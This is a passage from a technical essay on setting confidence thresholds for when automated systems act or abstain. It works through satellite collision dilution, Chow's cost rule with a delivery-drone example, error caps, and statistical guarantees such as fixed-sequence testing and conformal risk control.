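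Doku found inversions in a system that predicts film ratings. The confidence score was a count of past ratings, on the theory that more data makes predictions better. This worked for new users. The typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system declined to predict more of its lowest-scoring cases, up to a quarter of them. When Doku instead trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, dropping the lowest-scoring tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035, which was worse than predicting everything. Long-standing users had the highest counts, but their tastes had changed, which a count of old ratings doesn't reflect.

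Adjusting the threshold to recent data didn't solve the problem. With 15% of cases dropped, the average error was 1.032 with the adjustment and 1.028 without it. Disagreement among five models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small increase along the way. The differences are all small, and Doku notes that the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset. The explanation is still plausible, because adjusting a threshold can't add information the score lacks.

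A hospital test had no inversions. Doku's program assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of twelve care pathways.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the program would handle about 800 stays and get roughly 110 of them wrong. Staff would have to review the other 9,200, of which about 2,800 would be false aborts. The score ranks cases very well, but the program is right so seldom that it can handle few stays on its own. Its 86% accuracy on the stays it handles also doesn't mean that 86% of those patients would get the right care, because an algorithm derived the twelve pathways from hospital records.

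### When worse tracking makes a satellite look safer

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. In a conjunction, acting means that the satellite stays on course, and the fallback is a manoeuvre to change its orbit. The confidence score is the computed probability of a safe pass, which is one minus the probability of collision. Hejduk, Snow and Newman write in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that operators typically manoeuvre when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.9999.

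Analysts start from the estimated distance at closest approach, d, and treat the error in that estimate as a bell-shaped cloud. The collision probability is the share of the cloud that falls inside a circle whose radius, R, is the combined size of the two objects. If the uncertainty σ is the same in every direction and much larger than R, then

collision probability ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

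Suppose R is 10 metres and the estimated miss distance is 500 metres. The result depends heavily on the quality of the tracking:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Computed collision probability | Manoeuvre? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 50 million | No |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | No |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 23,000 | No |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 500,000 | No |

The probability is low in the top row because good tracking shows the objects will miss, and low in the bottom row because the objects could be almost anywhere. Engineers call the second effect dilution. Hejduk and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, they are certainly not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side, but we have no evidence that they are far apart.

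Dilution can disable the abort rule. The collision probability is highest when the estimated miss distance is zero, where it is about R²/2σ². With R at 10 metres, even this maximum stays below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 whenever σ exceeds about 707 metres. With tracking that poor, no measurement could trigger a manoeuvre, even for two satellites on a direct collision course. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) warns that the share of collisions the rule misses can be orders of magnitude higher than the threshold suggests.

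Analysts usually discover a conjunction about seven days ahead, when the uncertainty is large. Better tracking often resolves that uncertainty in time. As analysts collect more data, the computed collision probability tends to rise to a peak, then drop sharply once it becomes clear that the objects will miss. But operators usually have to commit to a manoeuvre about two days ahead, when the tracking may still be poor.

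### The false confidence theorem and the replies to it

In 2019 Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson argued that dilution is one case of a wider problem, which they called false confidence. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, explain that for any such method there is a false statement that will very probably receive a very high probability. In symbols, let θ be the true value and Q_Y the distribution computed from data Y. For any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that doesn't contain θ but for which

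P( Q_Y(A) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p

The proof is less mysterious than the result. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, illustrates it with a tiny circle drawn around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, anyone would have given a probability close to 1 to the false statement that the bullet would land outside that circle. According to the essay, this is not paradoxical, and neither is giving a low probability to a collision between two satellites about which we know nothing. Collisions are rare, so we need evidence to predict one.

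*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) rejects the idea that the theorem applies only to tiny circles drawn after the fact, which would let engineers ignore it. The worst cases Carmichael and Williams found arise when analysts use a nonlinear formula to reduce several unknowns to one number, such as a distance computed from coordinates. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) shows that the problem affects, roughly, statements that the truth lies outside a convex region. "The satellites will miss" is such a statement, because it places their relative position outside a disc.

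The reply about rare events is stronger, but it depends on the starting assumptions. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the usual calculation starts by spreading probability evenly over a vast range of positions, which makes a collision extremely improbable before any data arrive. The data will seldom raise that probability to many times its starting value. This is reassuring to analysts who believe the starting assumption, but to those who don't, it means that the probability will probably stay low even when a collision is imminent.

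The two sides are largely judging different properties of the score: its calibration and its ability to rank conjunctions by risk. Suppose a million poorly tracked conjunctions include two collisions, and the computed probability is 2 in a million for every one of them. The score is perfectly calibrated, as the Bayesian reply requires, but it can't rank the conjunctions because it is the same for all of them, as with the score that gave 0.70 to every prediction. A rule based on it would miss both collisions.

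Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, proposed a different score, the confidence distribution. They simulated satellites passing 1.99 units apart with a combined radius of 2.00, so the satellites just collide. As measurement noise increased, the standard calculation gave rising probabilities of a miss. The confidence distribution is based on how often satellites exactly 2.00 apart would produce a measured distance at least as large as the one observed. It gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time, however noisy the data. For a measured distance of 5.00 with σ at 2.50, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard calculation gave just under 5%.

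Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, objected that the theorem applies to confidence distributions too. When the true distance is 2, for example, a confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they agreed that confidence distributions are reliable for one-sided questions, and that satellite operators ask only whether the distance is below a limit. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) argues that a method can cure dilution without eliminating false confidence. The confidence distribution seems to avoid dilution for an abort rule with a single limit.

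It would, however, cause many more manoeuvres. In the 500-metre example with σ at 1,000 metres, it gives about 88% confidence in a collision, while the computed probability is 1 in 23,000. The 88% means that the data come nowhere near ruling out a collision. It is not a forecast, since hardly any such conjunctions end in one. Balch wants operators to rule out a collision every time, a standard quoted in C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020) as "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision".

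Hejduk and colleagues at NASA's collision-avoidance programme accept that a diluted probability is not evidence of safety, but they still wouldn't manoeuvre because of one. A manoeuvre interrupts the mission and can itself fail, for example if a thruster sticks. They also estimate that about 95% of the debris capable of ending a mission is too small to track, so every operator already accepts most of the collision risk. Using records of about 11,000 conjunctions involving twelve NASA spacecraft, they counted how many poorly tracked ones would require a manoeuvre under each of three rules. One, the "maximum probability" rule, uses the highest collision probability found by shrinking the assumed uncertainty. Another, the "separation" rule, requires the 95% uncertainty region to stay clear of the collision circle, which is close to Balch's standard.

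| Days before closest approach | Standard rule | Maximum probability | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |

At two days, the maximum-probability rule doubles the number of manoeuvres and the separation rule multiplies it by 7.6. Hejduk and colleagues concluded that operators could not sustain the separation rule, and that even the maximum-probability rule would become too burdensome as new radars found more debris. They counted the manoeuvres each rule would require but not the collisions it would prevent, a number that is very hard to measure because collisions are so rare.

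Operators can still use the maximum probability as a warning without making it the decision rule. *Pc Dilution*, documentation from the conjunction service Satcat, describes a system that flags diluted cases and reports the maximum probability beside the ordinary one. In the 500-metre example with σ at 1,000 metres, an operator would see a probability of 1 in 23,000 and a maximum of 1 in 6,800, and could ask for more tracking while there was still time to manoeuvre.

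## Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

If satellite operators' probabilities are accurate, manoeuvring at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 makes sense only if a collision costs about 10,000 times as much as a manoeuvre. Every threshold implies such a cost ratio, so a designer who can estimate the two costs can calculate the threshold from them.

### Chow's rule

Let W be the cost of a wrongful action, A the cost of an abort, and p the probability that acting would be right. Assume that a right action costs nothing. Acting then costs W with probability 1 − p, an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Aborting costs A in every case. Acting is at least as good as aborting when

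(1 − p)W ≤ A

Dividing both sides by W gives 1 − p ≤ A/W, so the system should act when

p ≥ 1 − A/W

This is Chow's rule with the threshold written in terms of costs. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a wrongful action costing 200 and an abort costing 5 give the same threshold, 0.975, as costs of 40 and 1. If an abort costs as much as a wrongful action, the threshold falls to zero and the system should always act. When a system chooses between two answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time. The system therefore gains nothing by abstaining once abstaining costs half as much as an error, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Answer or Abstain*.

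Chow's 1957 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives a more general version in which a right answer also has a cost, C. The threshold is then (W − A)/(W − C). Chow measured costs in dollars or units of utility and let them differ between mistakes, since misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a 9.

### The drone's costs

Suppose a landing at an obstructed site costs the delivery drone's operator 200 and an abort costs 5, whether or not the site was clear. Chow's rule then gives a threshold of 0.975. The table shows a check of this threshold against the 10,000 approaches, with a higher abort cost of 10 in the last column.

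| Threshold | Wrongful landings | Aborts | Total | Total if an abort costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always land) | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.80 | 27,200 | 1,500 | 28,700 | 30,200 |
| 0.95 | 15,200 | 4,000 | 19,200 | 23,200 |
| 0.975 | 9,600 | 7,500 | 17,100 | 24,600 |
| 0.99 | 4,200 | 15,000 | 19,200 | 34,200 |

At a score of 0.975, an abort costs 5 and has a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a loss of 200, so it saves 5 on average. Aborts save more than they cost only at lower scores.

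The higher abort cost applies if the flight home is risky. Suppose 5% of returning drones run out of power and ditch, at a cost of 100 each. The average abort then costs 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10, and the threshold falls to 0.95. An operator who overlooked the ditchings would keep the threshold at 0.975 and incur costs of 24,600 instead of 23,200. Gaus and colleagues give a similar cost formula for robots, but it assumes a fixed cost of deferring and leaves out failures of the fallback. Adding the average cost of those failures to the cost of deferring corrects this omission.

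The operator needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a wrongful landing is than an abort. Raising the threshold from 0.975 to 0.99 adds about 56 aborts for each wrongful landing it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful landing is more than 56 times as bad as an abort. Lowering it from 0.975 to 0.95 prevents 700 aborts but adds 28 wrongful landings, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful landing is less than 25 times as bad. Repeating this comparison for each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the full list of break-even ratios.

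| Cost of a wrongful landing, in aborts | Cheapest of the listed thresholds |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.8 | None (always land) |
| 1.8 to 8.3 | 0.80 |
| 8.3 to 25 | 0.95 |
| 25 to 56 | 0.975 |
| 56 to 333 | 0.99 |
| More than 333 | Never land |

Two managers who put the ratio at 30 and 50 can therefore stop arguing, because both should choose 0.975.

### When a false abort costs more than a correct one

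Turning back from a clear site loses a delivery, while turning back from an obstructed one loses nothing that the drone could have delivered. Let F be the cost of a false abort and G the cost of a correct one. The expected cost of aborting becomes pF + (1 − p)G, and the system should act when

p ≥ (W − G) / (W − G + F)

If F and G both equal A, this reduces to Chow's rule. If a correct abort has zero cost, the threshold is W/(W + F). *StateComp* (2026) proves this second formula for language-model agents that compress their record of past steps to save space. In that setting, the wrongful action is compressing a step that the agent still needs.

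For the drone, removing the penalty for correct aborts barely changes the threshold, which moves from 0.975 to 200/205, or about 0.976, because nearly all aborts close to the threshold are false. The distinction between correct and false aborts matters much more when a false abort is worse than a wrongful action. Suppose the penalty is 10 for an unnecessary shock from an implanted defibrillator and 1,000 for failing to shock a dangerous heart rhythm. The device should then shock whenever the probability of a dangerous rhythm is at least 10/1,010, or about 1%.

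More detailed costs are harder to supply. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, counts six costs for a system that sorts cases into two classes and can reject cases from either class. The costs of errors may be clear from the application, but the costs of rejections are generally unknown, and Hu regards choosing them as a source of subjectivity. Different sets of costs can also produce the same thresholds, so nobody can work out the designers' exact costs from the thresholds alone. Hu proposes instead choosing thresholds by how much information the system's outputs carry about the true classes, which requires no costs. However, those thresholds still imply cost ratios that nobody has judged acceptable.

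### What the rule assumes

Chow's rule treats the score as a true probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) examines what happens when it isn't, using an example of osteoarthritis screening in which missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm. The program should therefore flag patients whose probability of disease is at least 1/3, rather than the usual 1/2. With accurate probabilities, the lower threshold cuts the expected cost by 17.4%. An overconfident model reports 23% for patients whose true probability is 40%, so it still doesn't flag them and the whole saving is lost.

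The probabilities need to be accurate mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. The drone's operator should therefore first check whether sites scoring around 0.975 are clear about 97.5% of the time. Separate thresholds can help if the errors in the probabilities differ between classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that, when the estimated probabilities were inaccurate, giving each class its own threshold worked better than Chow's single threshold on satellite and aerial images.

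The rule also assumes that the costs are known, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that in practice they usually aren't. *StateComp* proves its formula but still chooses its working thresholds from validation data (labelled cases set aside for this purpose) instead of assuming a cost ratio.

Finally, Chow's rule assumes that a decision in one case doesn't change the costs in another. This fails if fifty drones turn back at once and have to queue for one landing pad, because each extra abort then costs more than the last. The rule also minimises the average cost and doesn't account for how losses cluster. If a faulty software update makes many drones misjudge sites on the same day, the average annual cost may be no higher than if the errors were spread out, but the operator could face a combined loss that it can't afford.

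### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, consider two alternatives to assigning costs, partly because costs in different units are hard to combine. A person can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. They prove that, when the probabilities are known, the best rule under either approach has the same form as Chow's. It acts when the expected loss is below a threshold, aborts when it is above, and may choose at random when the two are equal.

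A cap on selective risk limits the average risk of the actions taken, so individual actions can exceed it. If a regulator caps the drone's selective risk at 0.6%, a threshold of 0.975 meets the cap, since 0.56% of landings are wrongful. But the drone can still land at a site with a 2.5% chance of being obstructed. The many safer landings bring down the average. A regulator who wants every landing to carry a risk of at most 0.6% should instead require a threshold of 0.994.

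Neyman–Pearson classification, a standard statistical method, caps the error rate in one class and minimises it in the other. For the drone, the cap could apply to the share of obstructed sites at which it lands. With a 20% cap, the operator would choose a threshold of 0.975. The drone would then land at 48 of the 300 obstructed sites, or 16%, even though only 0.56% of all its landings would be wrongful. A 10% cap would require a threshold of 0.99, which would more than double the false aborts.

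In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) cap the error rate for each class and minimise the number of abstentions. A hospital might allow a program to miss at most 1% of high-risk patients and wrongly flag at most 5% of healthy ones, and refer uncertain cases to a specialist. If the program had to classify every patient, it might not be able to meet both limits. If specialists are scarce, the hospital could instead set the referral rate by how many patients they can see. Chow's 1957 paper included a rule of this kind, which minimises errors at a fixed abstention rate.

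### When a cap leaves almost nothing

No threshold can meet an error cap that is lower than the error rate among the system's most confident cases. On EGO4D, the classifier that Gaus and colleagues tested was wrong on 19.9% of even its most confident tenth of predictions. A 5% cap would therefore restrict the robot to acting on less than a tenth of predictions, and possibly on none. The hospital program that assigned stays to care pathways could meet a 5% cap only by handling between about 1% and 3% of stays.

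Small changes to a cap can have large effects. Suppose every landing site scores 0.98 and the scores are accurate. A 2% cap on selective risk lets the drone land at any site, but a 1.9% cap makes it abort every landing. Kalan and colleagues prove that a similar jump can happen with their two caps, even when the designer knows all the probabilities. In the case they construct, the program never has to abstain if its error rates may equal the caps, but it must always abstain if they have to be strictly lower. The case is artificial because it limits the program to a narrow set of rules. Real scores usually vary enough to make the change more gradual.

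Coverage near zero may still be right. When Gaus and colleagues varied the cost of an error from half the cost of a deferral to 20 times that cost, the best rule changed from acting every time to deferring often. At the top of that range, an average action from the most confident tenth costs about four times as much as deferring (0.199 × 20), so setting the threshold from error costs would also leave the robot with few actions worth taking. The two methods give different results when aborting is dangerous. If most of the returning drones crashed, a cap on wrongful actions would still keep tightening the drone's rule, whereas Chow's rule would loosen it. Anyone who sets a cap should therefore publish the resulting number of aborts and the harm they cause.

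### Pricing harm to people

If a wrongful landing can injure someone, W has to include a value for the injury. Supporters of assigning this value can point out that operators imply one even when they don't state it. An operator who sets the drone's threshold at 0.95 is treating a wrongful landing as no worse than 20 aborts, even if no one has done the division. Stating the figure lets other people challenge it and helps a company notice that it values the same injury at 20 aborts in one city and 100 in another. Caps also imply values, which change with the difficulty of the sites.

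The case against pricing both errors on one scale is that enough small benefits can then outweigh a serious injury. With W at 200 and A at 5, avoiding 40 wasted flights justifies one collision, and the person in the garden never agreed to that exchange. The figures can also look more exact than the evidence behind them. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose weighing how far a weapon interferes with a principle, such as the protection of civilians, against the importance of the military interest. They write this as a formula but decline to put numbers into it because there is no agreement on acceptable risk and any values could seem arbitrary.

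Every threshold trades one harm against another, but that doesn't make every trade permissible. A legal duty can override the calculation, as the rule on doubtful targets does in war. A sensible compromise is to set limits on serious harm first, choose among the remaining thresholds by comparing the harms of each error, and publish the ratio that the chosen threshold implies. The drone's table of ratios makes this easier, since people who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that one mistaken engagement is as bad as somewhere between 25 and 56 aborts.

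### Who bears the errors and who chooses

The company that sets the threshold often pays for false aborts, while other people suffer most of the harm from wrongful actions. Suppose the drone's operator bears only 25 of the 200 that a wrongful landing costs, and residents bear the other 175. An operator that counted only its own costs would choose a threshold of 0.80.

| Threshold | Cost to operator | Cost to residents | Total |
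|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4,900 | 23,800 | 28,700 |
| 0.975 | 8,700 | 8,400 | 17,100 |

Choosing 0.80 saves the operator 3,800 but costs residents an extra 15,400. Making the company pay full compensation would remove the incentive to choose this threshold, at least for harms that money can repair. A regulator could also set the threshold directly.

Blanchard and colleagues explain that the duty of due care, a principle in the ethics of war, requires combatants to accept more risk themselves to reduce the risk to civilians. An army that weighted risks to soldiers and civilians equally might therefore set the confidence threshold for an attack too low.

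Blanchard and colleagues want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is tolerable. They acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the community that should decide when weapons are used across borders. The community is easier to identify for a delivery drone, and a city council could decide. Engineers would give the council the whole risk-coverage curve, with the number of errors of each type at every threshold and a description of who suffers them. The council would have to defend its choice in public.

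The council would also need to know how good the evidence is. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adjusting for this, so a harm that seems unlikely on weak evidence may rank alongside one that seems more likely on strong evidence. An estimate of 48 wrongful landings is more trustworthy if it comes from a year of flights over the same city than if it comes from a simulator.

### Why one threshold is usually wrong

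Costs vary from case to case, so the best threshold does too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a separate abort cost for each input. If W also varies, the threshold for case x is 1 − A(x)/W(x).

Location is the simplest example. Suppose the drone makes 10,000 approaches over farmland, where a wrongful landing costs 100, and another 10,000 near schools, where it costs 500. An abort costs 5 in both places, and the scores and obstructions are the same as in the original table.

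| Threshold | Farmland | Near schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 everywhere | 11,600 | 42,000 | 53,600 |
| 0.975 everywhere | 12,300 | 31,500 | 43,800 |
| 0.99 everywhere | 17,100 | 25,500 | 42,600 |
| 0.95 over farmland, 0.99 near schools | 11,600 | 25,500 | 37,100 |

Using two thresholds costs 13% less than using the best single threshold in the table. It also reduces false aborts over farmland without increasing wrongful landings near schools.

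The threshold depends on the phase of the action because the cost of aborting changes. A drone that arrives with a nearly empty battery is more likely to ditch on the way home. If this raises A from 5 to 20 while W stays at 200, the threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.90. For the same reason, pilots become more reluctant to reject a take-off as they approach V1.

The harm from each error also differs between groups of people. A person in a wheelchair may be slower to move out of the way of a descending drone, which raises W, while a housebound patient waiting for medicine loses more from a false abort, which raises A. If both apply at the same address, the two effects may cancel out. Erlygin and colleagues found that no fixed set of weights worked across all their recognition tests because the mix of errors varied. In some tests, most errors were strangers accepted as known, while in others most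 were known cases rejected. They chose their weights to rank errors well, not to reflect harm, so a company would still have to decide how bad each error is for the people it affects.

Using more thresholds leaves less data for setting each one. If the drone's operator divided the original 10,000 approaches among 50 neighbourhoods and set a threshold for each, every threshold would depend on about six obstructed sites.

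## Fitting the threshold to data

An operator who sets a threshold from past results has only a sample of cases, and the error rate in that sample may be lower than the true rate by chance. At a threshold of 0.975, the delivery drone made 48 wrongful landings out of 8,500, or 0.56%, which appears to meet a regulator's cap of 0.6%. But if the true rate were 0.65%, a sample of this size would contain 48 or fewer wrongful landings nearly one time in five. The regulator therefore needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

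### Holding out data and bounding the error rate

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that nobody used to train the system.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the actions the system would have taken and how many would have been wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

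The cases used to fit the threshold have to be new to the system, because a model tends to be right and confident about examples it trained on, which makes every threshold look safer than it is. They also have to include outcomes at low scores. If a drone has only landed at scores above 0.99, its operator has no evidence about a threshold of 0.95 unless someone checks the sites it rejected.

For step 3, suppose the system would have taken m actions, k of them wrong. The 95% upper bound is the error rate b that solves

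Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = 0.05

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. At any rate above the bound, a sample this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that this is the tightest bound possible for a single threshold fixed in advance.

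| Threshold | Landings | Wrongful | Observed rate | 95% bound | 95% bound, corrected for four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9,700 | 136 | 1.40% | 1.61% | 1.69% |
| 0.95 | 9,200 | 76 | 0.83% | 1.00% | 1.06% |
| 0.975 | 8,500 | 48 | 0.56% | 0.72% | 0.78% |
| 0.99 | 7,000 | 21 | 0.30% | 0.43% | 0.48% |

At 0.975 the bound is 0.72%, so the operator has not shown that the drone meets the 0.6% cap. Of the four thresholds, only 0.99 passes, and moving to it adds 1,473 false aborts. Those extra aborts result from uncertainty about the error rate. If the observed rate stayed the same, the operator could avoid them by collecting about 130,000 landings, roughly fifteen times as many.

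### How many cases a low limit requires

When the sample contains no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = 0.05, and the number of error-free actions needed at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Error-free actions needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single error raises the number of cases needed to show that the error rate is below 1% from 299 to 473. Only cases in which the system would act count towards these totals, so a system that acts in a tenth of cases needs about ten times as many labelled cases. At 10,000 approaches a year, the drone would need three centuries to show that its error rate is below one in a million, even if it landed every time and never made a mistake.

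### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 95% bound is reliable for one threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest that passes is more likely to accept a bad one by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if N independent tests each have a probability δ of wrongly passing a bad threshold, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With 20 tests at 5% each, this probability is 64%. Thresholds tested on the same data share most of their cases, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

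The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each has to pass at 1.25% instead of 5%, which gives the last column of the drone's table. If the regulator relaxed the cap to 0.75%, a threshold of 0.975 would pass without the correction, with a bound of 0.72%. The correction raises the bound to 0.78%, so the operator would have to use 0.99.

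Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The operator sets the order of the tests before looking at the data, usually from strictest to loosest. The operator then runs each test at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The drone passes at 0.99 (0.43%) and 0.975 (0.72%) but fails at 0.95 (1.00%), so the operator can use 0.975. The method needs no correction because the operator can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

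The starting threshold still matters. If the operator began at 0.999 and only 200 landings scored that high, even a perfect record would give a bound of about 1.5%. That exceeds the 0.75% cap, so the sequence would end at once. Meeting the cap requires at least 398 landings that score at or above the first threshold.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Geifman and El-Yaniv built the correction into a search. Their algorithm sorts the held-out cases by score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the bound on selective risk is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. The search needs about log₂ m tests for m cases, so with 5,000 cases it tries 13 thresholds and gives each a thirteenth of the permitted error probability. With high probability, the true selective risk is below the reported bound at every threshold tried.

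They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a classifier that was wrong 6.5% of the time. They set the threshold with about 5,000 images, checked it with another 5,000, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the bound would fail. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five. There, the method guaranteed a 2% error rate while the classifier answered almost 60% of images.

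This guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the system then acts rarely or the search ends with a bound well above the target. The search also works best when errors fall steadily as the threshold rises. An inversion of the kind Doku found in film ratings could send the search in the wrong direction and reduce coverage, though the reported bound would still be valid.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalises the approach. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit, and accepts the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. It corrects for testing many candidates with Bonferroni, fixed-sequence testing or a similar method. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every accepted setting then meets the limit. The operator can therefore use the same data to pick any of them, for instance the one with the fewest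 false aborts.

A candidate can combine several settings, and the method can enforce several limits at once. The drone's operator could search over pairs of a score threshold and a minimum battery level, while capping both wrongful landings and ditchings on the way home. Such pairs have no natural order from strict to loose, so the operator would have to learn a good order from a separate part of the data. If no pair passes, the operator has no setting with a guarantee.

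### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It adds one imaginary error to the count and asks whether the result is still within the limit:

(errors + 1) / (cases + 1) ≤ limit

Suppose the drone's operator wants at most 0.5% of all approaches, including aborted ones, to end in a wrongful landing. At a threshold of 0.975, the calculation gives 49/10,001, or 0.49%, which is within the limit, but the exact 95% upper bound for 48 errors in 10,000 approaches is 0.61%, which exceeds it.

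The method assumes that the held-out cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next approach is then equally likely to be any of the 10,001 cases. At most 49 of these are wrongful landings (the 48 held-out errors and possibly the next approach), so the chance that the next approach is one is at most about 49 in 10,001. Independent cases drawn from the same unchanging source are always exchangeable, but a winter approach and a set of summer approaches generally are not. The exact bound needs independence, which is a stronger condition. If most of the 48 errors happened on two foggy afternoons, the data contain much less information than 8,500 separate landings would.

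The two guarantees differ in how they protect against an unlucky sample. If a hundred operators each collect their own sample and set their own threshold, conformal risk control keeps their average error rate within the limit, but many individual operators may exceed it. With a 95% bound, each operator has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. A company with one fleet and one sample would usually want the 95% bound. Both guarantees cap an average error rate, so neither limits the risk of a particular landing.

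Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never increases as the rule gets stricter. Wrongful landings per approach meet this condition, because a stricter threshold can only remove landings. Selective risk, the share of landings that are wrongful, can increase because a stricter threshold also reduces the total number of landings.

### Bounding the errors among accepted cases

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) adapts the average guarantee to the cases a system accepts. The system first decides whether to accept a case, then returns a set of possible answers, which it can enlarge until the risk is low enough. Choosing the acceptance threshold from the held-out cases alone can break exchangeability, because the threshold is fitted to those cases and not to the new one, so the accepted held-out cases are no longer interchangeable with an accepted new case. One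 version of the method restores exchangeability by including the new case when it computes the threshold, but it has to repeat the calculation for every new case. A faster version reuses one threshold and gives a high-probability guarantee instead of an average one.

A set of answers doesn't help a drone that must either land or leave. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, deal with single answers, and their rule picks the loosest threshold at which

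errors + 1 ≤ limit × accepted cases

For the drone at a threshold of 0.975, this gives 49/8,500, or 0.576%. That is under the 0.6% cap, so the rule would allow 0.975, whereas the exact bound required 0.99. For a 1% limit, 100 error-free actions are enough instead of 299. On four question-answering benchmarks, the error rate among accepted answers stayed below the limit wherever the limit was achievable. The rule also retained more correct answers than methods based on 95% bounds, with a gain of 9% on one benchmark.

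Wang and colleagues present a theorem that an accepted answer is wrong with probability no higher than the limit, averaged over possible samples, but this can't be true in general. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, its score carries no information, and the limit is 1%. A sample of 100 cases contains no errors about 13% of the time, and the rule then lets the system act on everything. Otherwise, the rule forbids all action. Every action the system takes therefore has a 2% chance of being wrong. Averaging over samples doesn't lower that figure, because the samples in which the system stays idle contribute no actions.

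Requiring 299 error-free cases makes this mistake rare but still possible, since the same system would pass only 0.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues' rule is a reasonable way to choose a threshold when an operator already has good evidence that the system can meet the limit. To show a regulator that the system can meet it, the operator should use the high-probability bound.

### Guarantees for separate groups

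The overall error rate can stay within its bound even when the rate in one group of cases is high. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small language models that answered multiple-choice questions or abstained. They set a single threshold for all questions to limit the error rate to 10%, then changed the mix of question groups. The models exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

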